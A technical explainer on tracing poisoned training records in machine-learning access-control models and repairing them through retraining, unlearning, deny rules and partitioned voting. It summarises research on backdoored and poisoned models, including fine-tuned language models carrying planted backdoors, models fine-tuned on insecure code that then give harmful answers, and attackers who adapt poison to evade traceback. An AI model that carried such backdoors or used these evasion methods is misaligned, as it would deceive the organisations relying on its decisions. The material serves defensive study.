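Batch removal is practical for the models that many companies would use on a log this small. With 400 accounts, it would require 400 retrainings, which might take an afternoon with a small tree-based model. It would take far longer with a large neural network. The method also requires a log that includes the author of each record.

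### Grouping records by their effect on the model

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a method that finds the groups without provenance. It needs the model, all the training data and one wrong decision, and it works by discarding innocent records until only the responsible ones are left:

1. For every training record x, compute the gradient ∇ℓ(F(x), NULL) with respect to the weights in the model's last layer. F(x) is the model's output, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and NULL is an answer that gives every label the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing. Records with similar gradients affect the model in similar ways.
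2. Divide the records into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Make the model forget one cluster, by fine-tuning a copy to answer NULL on those records and keep the recorded labels on all the others.
4. Compare the loss on the wrong decision before and after. If it has not risen, the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without those records, so they are innocent. Discard them.
5. Divide the remaining records again, and continue until no cluster can be split or discarded.

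The difference in step 4 can be very large. In one attack on an image classifier, the average loss on the wrong decision was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 when it forgot the poisoned one. These losses correspond to confidence in the wrong label of about 91%, 98% and 0.1%, respectively.

Shan and colleagues tested six attacks in nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong decisions for each combination. Some attacks gave the poisoned records false labels, while others left the labels correct and altered only the inputs. The table shows five of the nine combinations.

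| Attack | Training records | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital trigger, small photographs | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Digital trigger, faces | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses as the trigger, faces | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Correct labels, no trigger, small photographs | 50,000 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Trigger in malware features | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

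These times are for one computer with a single graphics processor. Splitting the largest job over five machines reduced its time from 209 minutes to about 50.

The few poisoned records that the method missed had mostly done little harm. In the eyeglasses attack, leaving them out lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for the same number of poisoned records chosen at random.

Existing filters did much worse on the harder attacks. On the malware data, the dataset here most like an access log, the spectral signatures filter had 2.1% precision and 15.1% recall. That filter flags records with unusual internal values, while Shan and colleagues look for records that support a known wrong answer.

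Their results may not fully apply to the Logistics attack. The three attacks with false labels poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 0.12% in the example log. The formula in step 1 also leaves out the record's own label, which is a more basic problem. This did no harm in their tests because the poisoned photographs and files differed from the clean ones. In the example log, a false approval and a genuine refusal can have identical fields, so they would have identical gradients and fall into the same cluster.

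At best, the method would return all 100 privileged requests from Logistics, a precision of 60%. The investigator could drop the 38 refusals, since they lowered the score. That would leave 62 approvals and raise the precision to 97%, but the method still couldn't separate the 60 false approvals from the 2 genuine ones. Nobody seems to have tested it on this kind of subpopulation attack.

### Attackers who know about the method

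Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who fully understood the training process and the traceback method. These attackers tried to make poisoned records resemble clean ones, planted decoys and split the poison into separate groups. Most of these changes weakened the attack more than the traceback. In one test, disguising the records cut the attack's success from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the traceback's precision and recall both stayed above 95%. With a stronger disguise, the attack stopped working.

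Shan and colleagues' summary puts the largest loss of precision or recall below 4%, which seems slightly optimistic. In their detailed results for decoys, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, though by then the attack worked only 21% of the time. *UTrace* also describes attacks that evade traceback based on approximate unlearning, including some that weren't designed to evade it. The results of Shan and colleagues are strong evidence that traceback withstands the evasions they tried, but weaker evidence that it withstands others.

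The method can also help check whether poisoning caused the error. If forgetting either of the first two clusters weakens the wrong answer, no small group of records was responsible, and the method classifies the error as something other than poisoning. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 evasion attempts, in which the attacker altered only the input, and 500 ordinary mistakes, and found no false alarms. However, years of excess approvals for one department would also form a group of records that supports the wrong answer, so this check can't distinguish that history from an attack.

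### Influence functions

An influence estimate predicts how the model's output would change without a given record, so the investigator doesn't have to retrain. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to do this. If L is the loss, θ the weights and n the number of training records, removing record z changes the loss on a request q by about

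(1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The two gradients show whether training on the record and training on the request would move the weights in the same direction. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the loss over the whole training set rises as the weights change. A record has more influence if it moves the weights in a direction where that loss rises slowly.

The Logistics slice shows where the formula works and where it doesn't. Suppose the model has one weight for the slice, equal to the log-odds of approval, and only the slice's records affect it. The gradient of an approval is 0.62 − 1, or −0.38. The total resistance of the 100 records is 100 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 23.56. The formula predicts that removing one approval will raise the loss on the wrong grant by 0.38² / 23.56, or 0.0061, and the true rise is 0.0062.

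The estimate is far too low for the whole group. Adding up the predictions for all 60 false approvals gives a rise of 0.37, while removing them together raises the loss by 2.52, almost seven times as much. The formula describes the effect of very small changes to the training data, but removing the false approvals takes out 60% of the slice. All 62 approvals also get the same estimate, because the formula doesn't use any information about which ones are false.

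Koh and Liang assume that training has reached the exact minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Logistic regression can come close to meeting this assumption. For a logistic regression trained on handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched the results of removing records and retraining. They also report useful results on neural networks, which don't meet the assumptions.

Later tests have been less encouraging. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on the simplest of their image attacks, precision and recall were both below 69%. On a larger dataset, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Inverting H exactly for a model with p weights takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, so practical versions approximate the inverse.

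### Cheaper estimates from the training run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, measures how much the loss on a request fell each time the model trained on a particular record. The practical version uses k saved checkpoints with weights w₁ to wₖ and learning rates η₁ to ηₖ:

Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, q)

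A positive total means that training on record z pushed the model towards its answer on q, and a negative total means that it pushed the model away from that answer. The investigator can score a batch, such as everything an import account wrote, by adding up its records' totals. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes this extension and repeats an earlier warning that the method overestimates the influence of outliers with very large gradients.

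Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in a photograph dataset and ranking every record by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and another method. But they were searching for wrong labels, not starting from a wrong decision and tracing it back to records.

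The choice of checkpoints matters a lot. In a test on handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the final one did. This may be because the size of each record's gradient changes during training. In the example log, a model might start by scoring privileged requests from Logistics at 0.10, like those from everyone else. A false approval then has a gradient of size 0.90 and an honest refusal one of 0.10. By the end of training, the score has risen to 0.62, and the sizes are 0.38 and 0.62. If the investigator has only the final weights, the honest refusals look more important than the false approvals.

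*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Developers often keep only the last checkpoint to save space, but keeping several from the period when the loss was falling fastest is better for traceback.

TracIn can also score a record that the investigator found in a backup but can't confirm was in the training set. A high score means that training on the record would have pushed the model towards the wrong grant, but it doesn't show that the model trained on it.

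*TRAK* (2023) describes a method for larger models. The software trains several models or collects checkpoints, computes a gradient for every record, compresses each gradient by random projection and combines the results. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) writes the scores for a request q as

φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Here φ(q) is the request's compressed gradient, Φ contains the compressed gradients of all the training records, and Q gives each record a weight. The middle term serves a similar purpose to the inverse Hessian but is small enough to calculate. For a model with 300 million parameters and compressed gradients of 1,024 numbers, the projection matrix that compresses the gradients would take more than a terabyte to store, so TRAK's software generates it in pieces.

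*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, for a simplified class of models, that TRAK may fail to distinguish influential records from unrelated ones if the compressed gradients are too short. An investigator could check for this by repeating the calculation with longer compressed gradients and seeing whether the same records still rank highest.

All these formulas require gradients, which a random forest doesn't have. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted influence estimates to gradient-boosted decision trees in 2022. For a small tree-based access model, though, retraining without each batch in turn is simpler and directly measures that batch's effect on the decision.

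### Poisoned records that the model fits well

Gradient-based estimates can understate the influence of poisoned records, especially when an attack succeeds, because a record's gradient is close to zero once the model predicts its label confidently. Suppose the attacker used a new email domain with 60 false approvals and no refusals, and the model now scores such requests at 0.99. Each false approval has a gradient of size 0.01. An unrelated refusal that the model scores at 0.90 has a gradient 90 times as large, although the 60 approvals are the only reason for the wrong decision.

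Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, demonstrated the problem with a deliberately easy test. They trained networks on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled "aeroplane". The networks then classified every new zero as an aeroplane, whereas networks trained without the 150 images were close to guessing. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried four standard estimators, including influence functions and TracIn, but none consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential records, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

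Their correction is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracIn, this gives a method they call GAS:

Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(wᵢ, z), ∇ℓ(wᵢ, q))

With GAS, a record that is easy for the model to fit can score as high as one that is hard to fit. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on four attacks. They removed the highest-scoring records and retrained the model until it got a chosen target right.

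| Attack | Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned records removed | Clean records removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, with a trigger | About 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Photographs, with a trigger | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Text, one target phrase | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Photographs, one target, correct labels | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The row for the text attack is the most relevant because its share of poisoned records, 50 among about 67,000 clean ones, was even smaller than the example log's. GAS found nearly all 50 and removed roughly 13 clean records with them. That is a precision of about 79%, high enough for a person to check the removed records by hand.

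In the last row, a third of the poison stayed in the data even though the chosen target was fixed. An investigator who stopped as soon as the example model refused the request would also leave poison behind. Removing 25 false approvals lowers the score to 0.493 but leaves 35 in the log, so a slightly stronger request from Logistics would still succeed. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) warns that even full retraining can bring a trigger back if undiscovered poison remains. The search should therefore continue until removing more suspect records no longer changes the score.

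GAS can also find suspicious decisions that nobody has reported. If an unusually large number of records have a very high influence on one request, that request may be an attack's target. In the photograph tests with one target, the true target ranked first or near first on average. In access control, a legitimate rule for a very small team might produce the same pattern, so the policy's owner would have to check each case.

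Hammoudeh and Lowd list three situations in which the method may fail:

- The attack uses very few records.
- Poison makes up a large share of the data, such as 10%.
- The poisoned records influence the target no more than clean ones do.

They also tested an attacker who optimised the poison to evade GAS. The usual summary score for finding the poisoned records, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. But in one version of the test, the procedure removed just 17.5% of the poison before it corrected the target's prediction, so knowing the method could help an attacker keep some false records in the data.

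### Tracing fine-tuning data in language models

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) applies the same ideas to fine-tuned language models, tracing bad answers in poisoned Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compares gradients of the models' internal representations instead of their weights, and can score each word or part of a word in a training example after one backward pass through the model. In an access assistant, these scores might show whether the department name or another part of an old ticket led to a wrong decision. The planted backdoors worked more than 99% of the time and the planted factual errors 78% to 87% of the time, so a false link that affects only some requests would probably be harder to trace.

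High scores can also reflect an example's format. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) used an approximate form of influence functions to find which harmful fine-tuning examples had most affected an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Some of the top examples described ordinary crimes, but the highest-scoring ones also tended to be bullet lists. Help-desk tickets often follow a template, so an investigator could get a list of tickets that share a layout with the wrong answer. Comparing these with refused tickets in the same template would help rule this out.

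*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of tracing on ordinary-looking data. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and scored each by how well its gradient matched those of the model's harmful answers. They used AUC to measure how well the scores separated the two sets. AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, and guessing gives 0.5.

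The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and only 0.604 for a Qwen model. In a training set with 50,000 honest examples, an AUC of 0.865 would mean that an average of 6,750 honest examples rank above each bad one. An AUC of 0.604 would mean that an average of 19,800 do. Scores this weak can help a developer decide which fifth of a dataset to leave out, as Reddy and colleagues did in another experiment, but they aren't accurate enough to show that a particular ticket is bad.

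Their method is fast enough for real fine-tuning sets. It calculates gradients for only the last four blocks of the network and processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They also found that gradients computed from one model's answers don't always help to trace another model's answers. An investigator should therefore use wrong answers from the affected assistant, even if a similar public model is easier to work with.

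Access tickets may be easier to trace than code in one respect, because each ticket names a department and a resource. An investigator can first select the tickets that name the same department and resource as the wrong decision, then apply the influence estimates to that much smaller set. This would miss poison that never mentions the department, such as the attacks described earlier that worked through seemingly unrelated text.

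### From influential records to an explanation

Before blaming a batch, the investigator should confirm its effect by retraining, for example by training five models on the full data and five without the batch, each with a different random seed. If the first five all grant the request and the other five all refuse it, the probability of this split by chance is 1 in 252. The investigator has to choose the batch before these runs, because testing hundreds of batches and reporting the strongest result would make a chance finding much more likely. Five more runs with a random batch of the same size removed instead would show whether removing any data has the same effect.

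This establishes that the records caused the wrong decision, but not why they exist. To tell the possible explanations apart, the investigator needs the records' provenance and the activity of the accounts that wrote them.

| Explanation | Influence | Provenance | Account activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A small group of records controls the decision | Entries with no matching ticket, or changed after the original decision | Logins or bulk changes that the account's owner can't explain |
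| Labelling mistake | A small group of records controls the decision | One reviewer, instruction or script produced them | Normal work, often with the same error in other departments |
| Inherited bias | Many records each contribute a little | Many approvers over several years | Normal work, and people used the access they received |
| Policy change | Records from after one date control the decision | A dated decision by the policy's owner covers them | Many approvers change their practice at about the same time |

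These patterns are typical, but a careful insider could imitate some of them. Inherited bias is usually the easiest to recognise. If 31 approvers had each granted two of the 62 Logistics requests, removing any one approver's records would lower the score only to 0.612. An attacker with several stolen accounts could produce the same result, so the investigator should also check whether the approvals began suddenly and whether the accounts logged in from the same device.

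A mistake can look like an attack. Suppose the import script has one column out of place and reads "closed" as "approved". It would write a burst of false approvals from a single account, with no tickets to support them. The best evidence in that case is the script. If running it again on the original file produces the same 60 errors, they could be accidental. The investigator should still check who last changed the script and whether the error affects all departments or only Logistics.

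How much proof an organisation needs depends on what it plans to do. It needs the least to leave the records out of the next training run, because it doesn't have to prove intent. To suspend an account, it needs evidence that the account wrote the records, and perhaps signs that somebody misused the account. To call the event an attack, it needs evidence of intent and should have checked and ruled out the innocent explanations.

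### Naming a person

Precision is calculated over records, so it can be misleading about people. Suppose one employee wrote the 60 false approvals and 15 colleagues each wrote one of the other records in the batch. The precision is still 80%, but 15 of the 16 people on the list did nothing wrong.

An attacker can also try to frame an innocent data supplier by crafting a wrong decision that traceback will link to that supplier's data. Shan and colleagues, who describe this as a "false flag", think it would be difficult because the attacker would need access to the training data, but they did not study how well it might work. They advise against assigning blame without reliable provenance and a person's confirmation.

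A signed record shows which account or key wrote it. To connect the account with a person, the investigator needs login records, the device and network used for each session, and evidence that nobody else had the password or key. An import account is especially weak evidence of who made an entry, because a script uses it and several administrators may be able to edit the script. The investigator should also check that the times of the entries match when the suspect was working or connected, and look for the same activity in systems that the suspect couldn't alter.

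The person who received the wrong grant may not have known about the false link, so benefiting from the grant is weak evidence that they poisoned the data. Repeated attempts to use the new rights, or a request for them minutes after the poisoned model went into service, would be stronger evidence that someone knew about the link.

If the case could lead to dismissal or prosecution, the organisation also has to show that nobody changed the evidence after it was collected. That means hashing the saved model, data and logs, recording everyone who handled them, and letting a second person repeat the analysis on a copy. The account's owner should have a chance to explain the entries, since the logs may not show that someone shared a password or that a manager gave an instruction.

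## Removing the association and limiting the damage

An organisation can start limiting the damage before it knows who wrote the false records. Once tests show that the model wrongly grants privileged requests from Logistics, the work should go in this order:

1. Stop the model from granting privileged requests from Logistics automatically, and send them to a person.
2. Review the privileged access that Logistics staff have already received, and revoke whatever the policy forbids.
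3. Repair the model.
4. Repeat the tests that exposed the fault.
5. Correct the wrong grants in the log before anyone trains on it again.

Suspending automatic grants adds little work, because a person could easily decide all 40 requests in the slice. If the fault might affect other departments, the organisation can extend the suspension to all 2,000 privileged requests for a few days. The suspension should also cover proxies, such as the cost centre that Logistics uses. The program that carries out the model's decisions has to enforce it, not the model itself.

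The reviewer should revoke access before repairing the model, because someone with administrator rights may be able to edit the log or the repaired model. In the earlier example, the reviewer would revoke 38 of the 40 new grants that the poisoned model made to Logistics. Someone whose rights are revoked may already have used them to create a second account or copy a password, so the reviewer should also check the target systems' logs from the time of each grant onward.

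After removing the attacker's 60 records, the organisation can restore the slice's true approval rate of 5% (4 out of 80) by relabelling those 38 wrong grants in the log as refusals. Deleting them instead would leave 4 approvals out of 42, or 9.5%. A separate field can preserve the model's original decision for investigators.

The auditor should repeat the tests with new requests, because a model repaired using the old ones may have learned only those answers. The auditor should also measure false denials and test other departments, since a repair can cause new errors. The suspension should stay in place until the model passes.

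### Retraining on a corrected log

The most reliable repair is to train a new model without the false records. This requires a full training run, which takes little compute for a small tree-based model on 50,000 records but a lot for a large language model. The next table shows how different corrections would change the example log. The score is the new model's estimated probability of approval for a privileged request from Logistics.

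| Change before retraining | Logistics slice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 approved of 100 | 0.62 |
| Remove all 60 false approvals | 2 of 40 | 0.05 |
| Remove 48 of the 60 | 14 of 52 | 0.27 |
| Remove the whole slice | No records | About 0.10 |
| Add 520 refusals | 62 of 620 | 0.10 |
| Drop the department field | 62 of 100, identified by cost centre and office | 0.62 |

Retraining can fail if the investigator has found only some of the false records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated, and removing 80% of the manipulated records before retraining was not enough to remove the harm. In the example log, removing 80% lowers the score to 0.27, so the model would refuse a typical request. But the odds of approval are still seven times what they would be with a clean model, so the model would approve any request that a clean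 model would rate above 12.5%.

An investigator who can't tell the false approvals from the genuine ones can remove the whole Logistics slice. The model then has to rely on privileged requests from other departments, which approvers granted about 10% of the time. The investigator doesn't have to judge individual records, but removing the slice also discards the genuine ones, so the model can no longer learn which Logistics staff have a good reason for privileged access. Any false records in other slices remain.

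The opposite approach is to add refusals. A program can generate forbidden requests from the written policy and label them as refusals, as in the tests described earlier. Adding 24 refusals would bring the slice down to 50%, but reaching the company-wide rate of about 10% takes 520. The generated records need to vary in job title and resource and include some allowed requests, or the model may learn to refuse everything from Logistics.

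### Dropping the attribute

Removing the department field may work only temporarily. In the earlier example, where cost centre and office also carried part of the link, neutralising the department field makes the model refuse the request. If the developers then retrain on the same log without that field, the new model can learn the full link from cost centre and office, which still identify everyone in Logistics, and the score returns to 0.62.

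The developers could remove every proxy too, but they would lose information the policy legitimately uses. A model that can't tell finance staff from warehouse staff can't give only finance staff access to payroll. Dropping an attribute makes sense where the policy never depends on it or its proxies. Otherwise, the developers still have to remove the false records.

### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data, ideally with less compute than retraining. Exact methods produce a model that training without those records could have produced, while approximate methods adjust the existing weights to try to get a similar result.

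*Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes SISA, an exact method that divides the data into groups and trains a separate model on each. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases, 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times faster on the much harder ImageNet photographs, with a small loss of accuracy.

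The amount of retraining depends on how many groups contain false records. If the company had divided the example log at random into 20 groups, the 60 false approvals would probably affect 19 of them, and the developer would have to retrain nearly everything. If one account wrote all 60, keeping each approver's records together would confine them to one group.

Researchers have studied unlearning for access control since at least 2023, when Llamas, Preuveneers and Joosen published *Effective Machine Learning-based Access Control Administration through Unlearning*. Their follow-up, *Certified unlearning for a trustworthy machine learning-based access control administration*, covers exact and approximate methods and reports that unlearning was effective both for reverting policies and for addressing vulnerabilities that emerge while a model is in use. However, reverting a policy is easier than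 removing poison, because the company can look up which records the old policy produced.

The evidence on poisoning itself is much less favourable. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk et al. (2025) found that unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, across several kinds of attack and model, even when given every poisoned record. They conclude that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

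*MUBox* (2025) also found that the result depends on the attack. It tested repairs to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, again assuming that the developer had identified all the poison. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 records with false labels, but not when removing 5,000. The effectiveness of unlearning also varied widely between false labels and backdoors.

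*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning" for language models, helps explain why a repair can look successful when it isn't. Poisoned examples usually teach a model a behaviour rather than a text to recite. An access assistant might therefore stop reproducing the wording of a false ticket but still favour Logistics, so the auditor has to test the assistant's decisions.

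Some approximate methods can work from an incomplete list of false records, which is a possible advantage over retraining. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), which weakens the weights that matter most to the identified records, removed an image backdoor when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned data. Schoepf developed a variant that removed poison more effectively and reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

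This approach might suit the Logistics link. If the model forgot everything specific to privileged requests from Logistics, it would probably fall back on the company-wide rate and refuse most of them. However, the backdoor in those experiments had an artificial trigger, and nobody seems to have tested the method on a real department that also has unpoisoned records.

Some approximate methods are certified, meaning a proof limits how far the repaired model can differ from a retrained one. *Poisoning Attacks on Certified Machine Unlearning* (2021) cites a certified method that was about a thousand times faster than retraining, but warns that this kind of speedup depends on nobody trying to make removal slow. An attacker can design records whose removal forces a full retraining, which eliminates the speedup.

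Unlearning offers little benefit for a small access model, because retraining one doesn't take much time or compute. Unlearning is more useful as a temporary measure for a large language model that the company can't quickly retrain, while people still decide the affected requests.

### Further fine-tuning

Training the existing model a little more on clean examples usually takes less compute than retraining from scratch. However, it did little to stop the leaks in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, and it weakened Souly and colleagues' language-switch backdoor only slowly.

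General clean examples may work poorly because few of them contradict the hidden behaviour. A company that knows about the Logistics link can write examples that contradict it, in which Logistics staff ask for privileged access and the assistant refuses. This should work better, though those studies didn't test it on access decisions. The assistant could still link the phrase "warehouse team" to privileged access, or learn to refuse Logistics staff the ordinary access they need.

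### Deny rules outside the model

Unlike these repairs, a fixed deny rule doesn't depend on the model behaving as intended. After the model decides, a small conventional program checks the request against a list of forbidden cases and refuses any match, whatever the model decided. This works even if an attacker controls all the training data, provided that every request goes through the program and the user's attributes are correct.

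Writing the list is the hard part. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) checked deny rules for the five ABAC Lab policies described earlier. One of the researchers and three language models wrote the rules from prohibitions in the policies' plain-language descriptions, without seeing the formal rules. Sarghaleh and Hazrati then counted the deny rules that forbade at least one request the policy allows.

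The next table covers rules copied from explicit restrictions, such as "only members of X may do Y". The last two columns show the share of all permitted requests that each writer's full list would have withheld if a company had used it unchecked.

| Writer | Faulty rules | Withheld, document system | Withheld, workforce system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 (70%) | 52% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 16% | 55% |
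| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 (58%) | 27% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 (66%) | 70% | 78% |

Only these two policies contain explicit restrictions, so the figures are not an estimate for companies in general. The researcher had also seen the results of the checks, and the models all come from one provider. Professional policy writers might do better or worse. But the four writers often failed on the same sentences, including 15 where everyone who wrote a rule got it wrong.

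Deny rules can wrongly block requests because a sentence with "only" usually applies to one section of a policy, while a request is permitted if any rule in the whole policy allows it. In the document system, one sentence allows only the sales department to send, view or search invoices, but another rule lets auditors read them. A deny rule copied faithfully from the first sentence stops the auditors from reading invoices. Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced about 137,000 such conflicts and found that 97% came from a rule other than the one the writer had copied. Limiting each deny rule to the organisation named in its section fixed only 11 of 79 faulty rules.

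### Checking every combination

A program can check each deny rule against the formal policy on every possible combination of user, resource and action, looking for requests that the rule would refuse but the policy grants. If it finds any, somebody has to narrow or discard the rule. The document system has 600,000 combinations, and a laptop from 2014 built the full list in under half a second.

Sampling is a poor substitute for checking every combination. A rule that wrongly forbids 400 of the 600,000 combinations would pass a check of 1,000 random requests about half the time.

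The program should also count how many requests each rule covers, because a rule that covers none passes the first check without protecting anything. Of the 113 rules that the language models wrote, 12 covered no requests. For example, one restriction applied to "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered.

The same check applies to Logistics. The rule "Refuse administrator rights to everyone in Logistics" would stop the false permits, but it would fail the check if the policy allows the two requests that honest approvers granted. The organisation would then have to add an exception for those two jobs. During an incident, it can use the broad rule immediately if the program sends matching requests to a person instead of refusing them, since a mistake would then only cause a delay.

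An organisation without a formal policy can't run this check. It can ask resource owners to confirm a few narrow prohibitions, but it won't know what else is forbidden.

### Requests that the rules don't cover

A deny rule blocks only the requests it covers, so the organisation is still exposed wherever nobody wrote a rule. Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured this with models trained on data with 15% of the labels randomly reversed. The checked rules covered 4.2% of possible requests in the document system and 15.7% in the workforce system.

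| System | Document false permits | Document false denials | Workforce false permits | Workforce false denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| With checked rules | 28.4% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| With unchecked rules | 8.0% | 53.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| With a strict score threshold | 1.0% | 69.5% | 1.0% | 22.1% |

The checked rules removed every false permit they covered and caused no false denials, but they did not cover most false permits. The unchecked rules look much better on false permits alone, but they deny more than half of what the policies allow.

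The same problem affects designs in which readable rules decide some requests and the model decides the rest. In the document system, one automatic method of choosing rules produced a set that refused every request, so it had no false permits and 100% false denials. Four of the five methods tested there improved one error rate and worsened the other. The fifth improved both, but only with one of four model settings. In the workforce system, all five methods improved one error rate and worsened the other. A company comparing designs therefore has to decide how many false denials it will accept to prevent one false permit.

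The strict threshold in the last row comes from a separate set of requests with correct labels. The system grants a request only if the model scores it higher than nearly all the forbidden requests in that set, which keeps the company-wide false-permit rate near a chosen target, here 1%. A model that granted every forbidden privileged request from Logistics could still meet that target, because its company-wide rate would be only 0.6%.

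Deny rules also fail if the program doesn't receive the attributes they depend on. When Sarghaleh and Hazrati removed some attributes in a test on a synthetic policy, the program missed about 60% of the requests that its rules should have stopped. A model that granted everything would have let all the missed requests through. If the department field is empty, it is safer to refuse the request or send it to a person.

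### Voting among separately trained models

A developer can also limit the damage by preventing any one record from influencing the whole system. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, uses a hash of each training record to assign it to one of many groups. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every request.

The guarantee holds because each record belongs to one group, so adding a record can change at most one model's vote. Each vote that switches from the leading side to the other reduces the lead by two. If the system treats a tie as a refusal, an attacker who adds m records cannot turn a refusal with a lead of at least 2m into a grant.

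Withstanding the 60 false approvals therefore requires a lead of 120 votes, and so at least 120 models. With exactly 120, every model would have to refuse the request when trained on clean data. Each would be trained on about 417 records, including about 17 privileged requests from the whole company. There would be, on average, only one privileged Logistics request for every three models, so most models would have no example of when Logistics staff should receive elevated privileges.

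The guarantee covers the worst case, in which every false record reaches a different model. A random assignment would put the 60 records into about 47 of the 120 groups. Even if the models trained on those 47 groups all voted to grant the request, the other 73 could outvote them.

The same limit applies to small groups with genuine privileges. If a specialist team's right to a server appears in only 20 records, those records can change at most 20 votes, and the system will probably refuse the team. Using more models makes a large lead in votes easier to reach but leaves each model with less data. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) notes that some guarantees of this kind have needed more than 1,000 models. With 1,000, each model would have 50 records from the example log, and about one in seven models would have no records of privileged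 requests. Those models would be trained mostly on approvals, so they might grant a privileged request.

An investigator can also use the vote to check a past grant. If the grant won by more than 120 votes, no set of 60 added records can have caused it. A person could review any grant with a smaller lead. The vote doesn't test whether the honest records were right, so a department that approvers favoured for years would still win its votes.

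Assigning records to models by the approver's account, rather than individually, could make the guarantee much easier to achieve. If one account wrote all 60 false approvals, they would affect only one model's vote. The groups would be uneven, because some approvers handle far more requests than others, and an attacker with many accounts could still influence many models. Nobody seems to have tested this on access logs.

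Bena and colleagues propose a variant that takes less computation because it needs only a moderate number of models. It estimates how likely each record is to be poisoned, uses those estimates to divide the records into groups, and takes a majority vote among the models. It keeps suspicious records because some of them would be legitimate. They report that it withstood poisoning better than existing voting methods if the training set was sufficiently robust to begin with. This result is experimental, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will withstand any particular number of false records.

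Their tests resemble the access-log case in some ways, since they used tabular data, yes/no decisions and an attacker who reverses labels. But that attacker wanted the model to miss one class of record in general, not to favour one department. In the Logistics slice, false approvals outnumber genuine refusals, so a risk estimate based on unusual labels could rate the refusals as more suspicious than the approvals.
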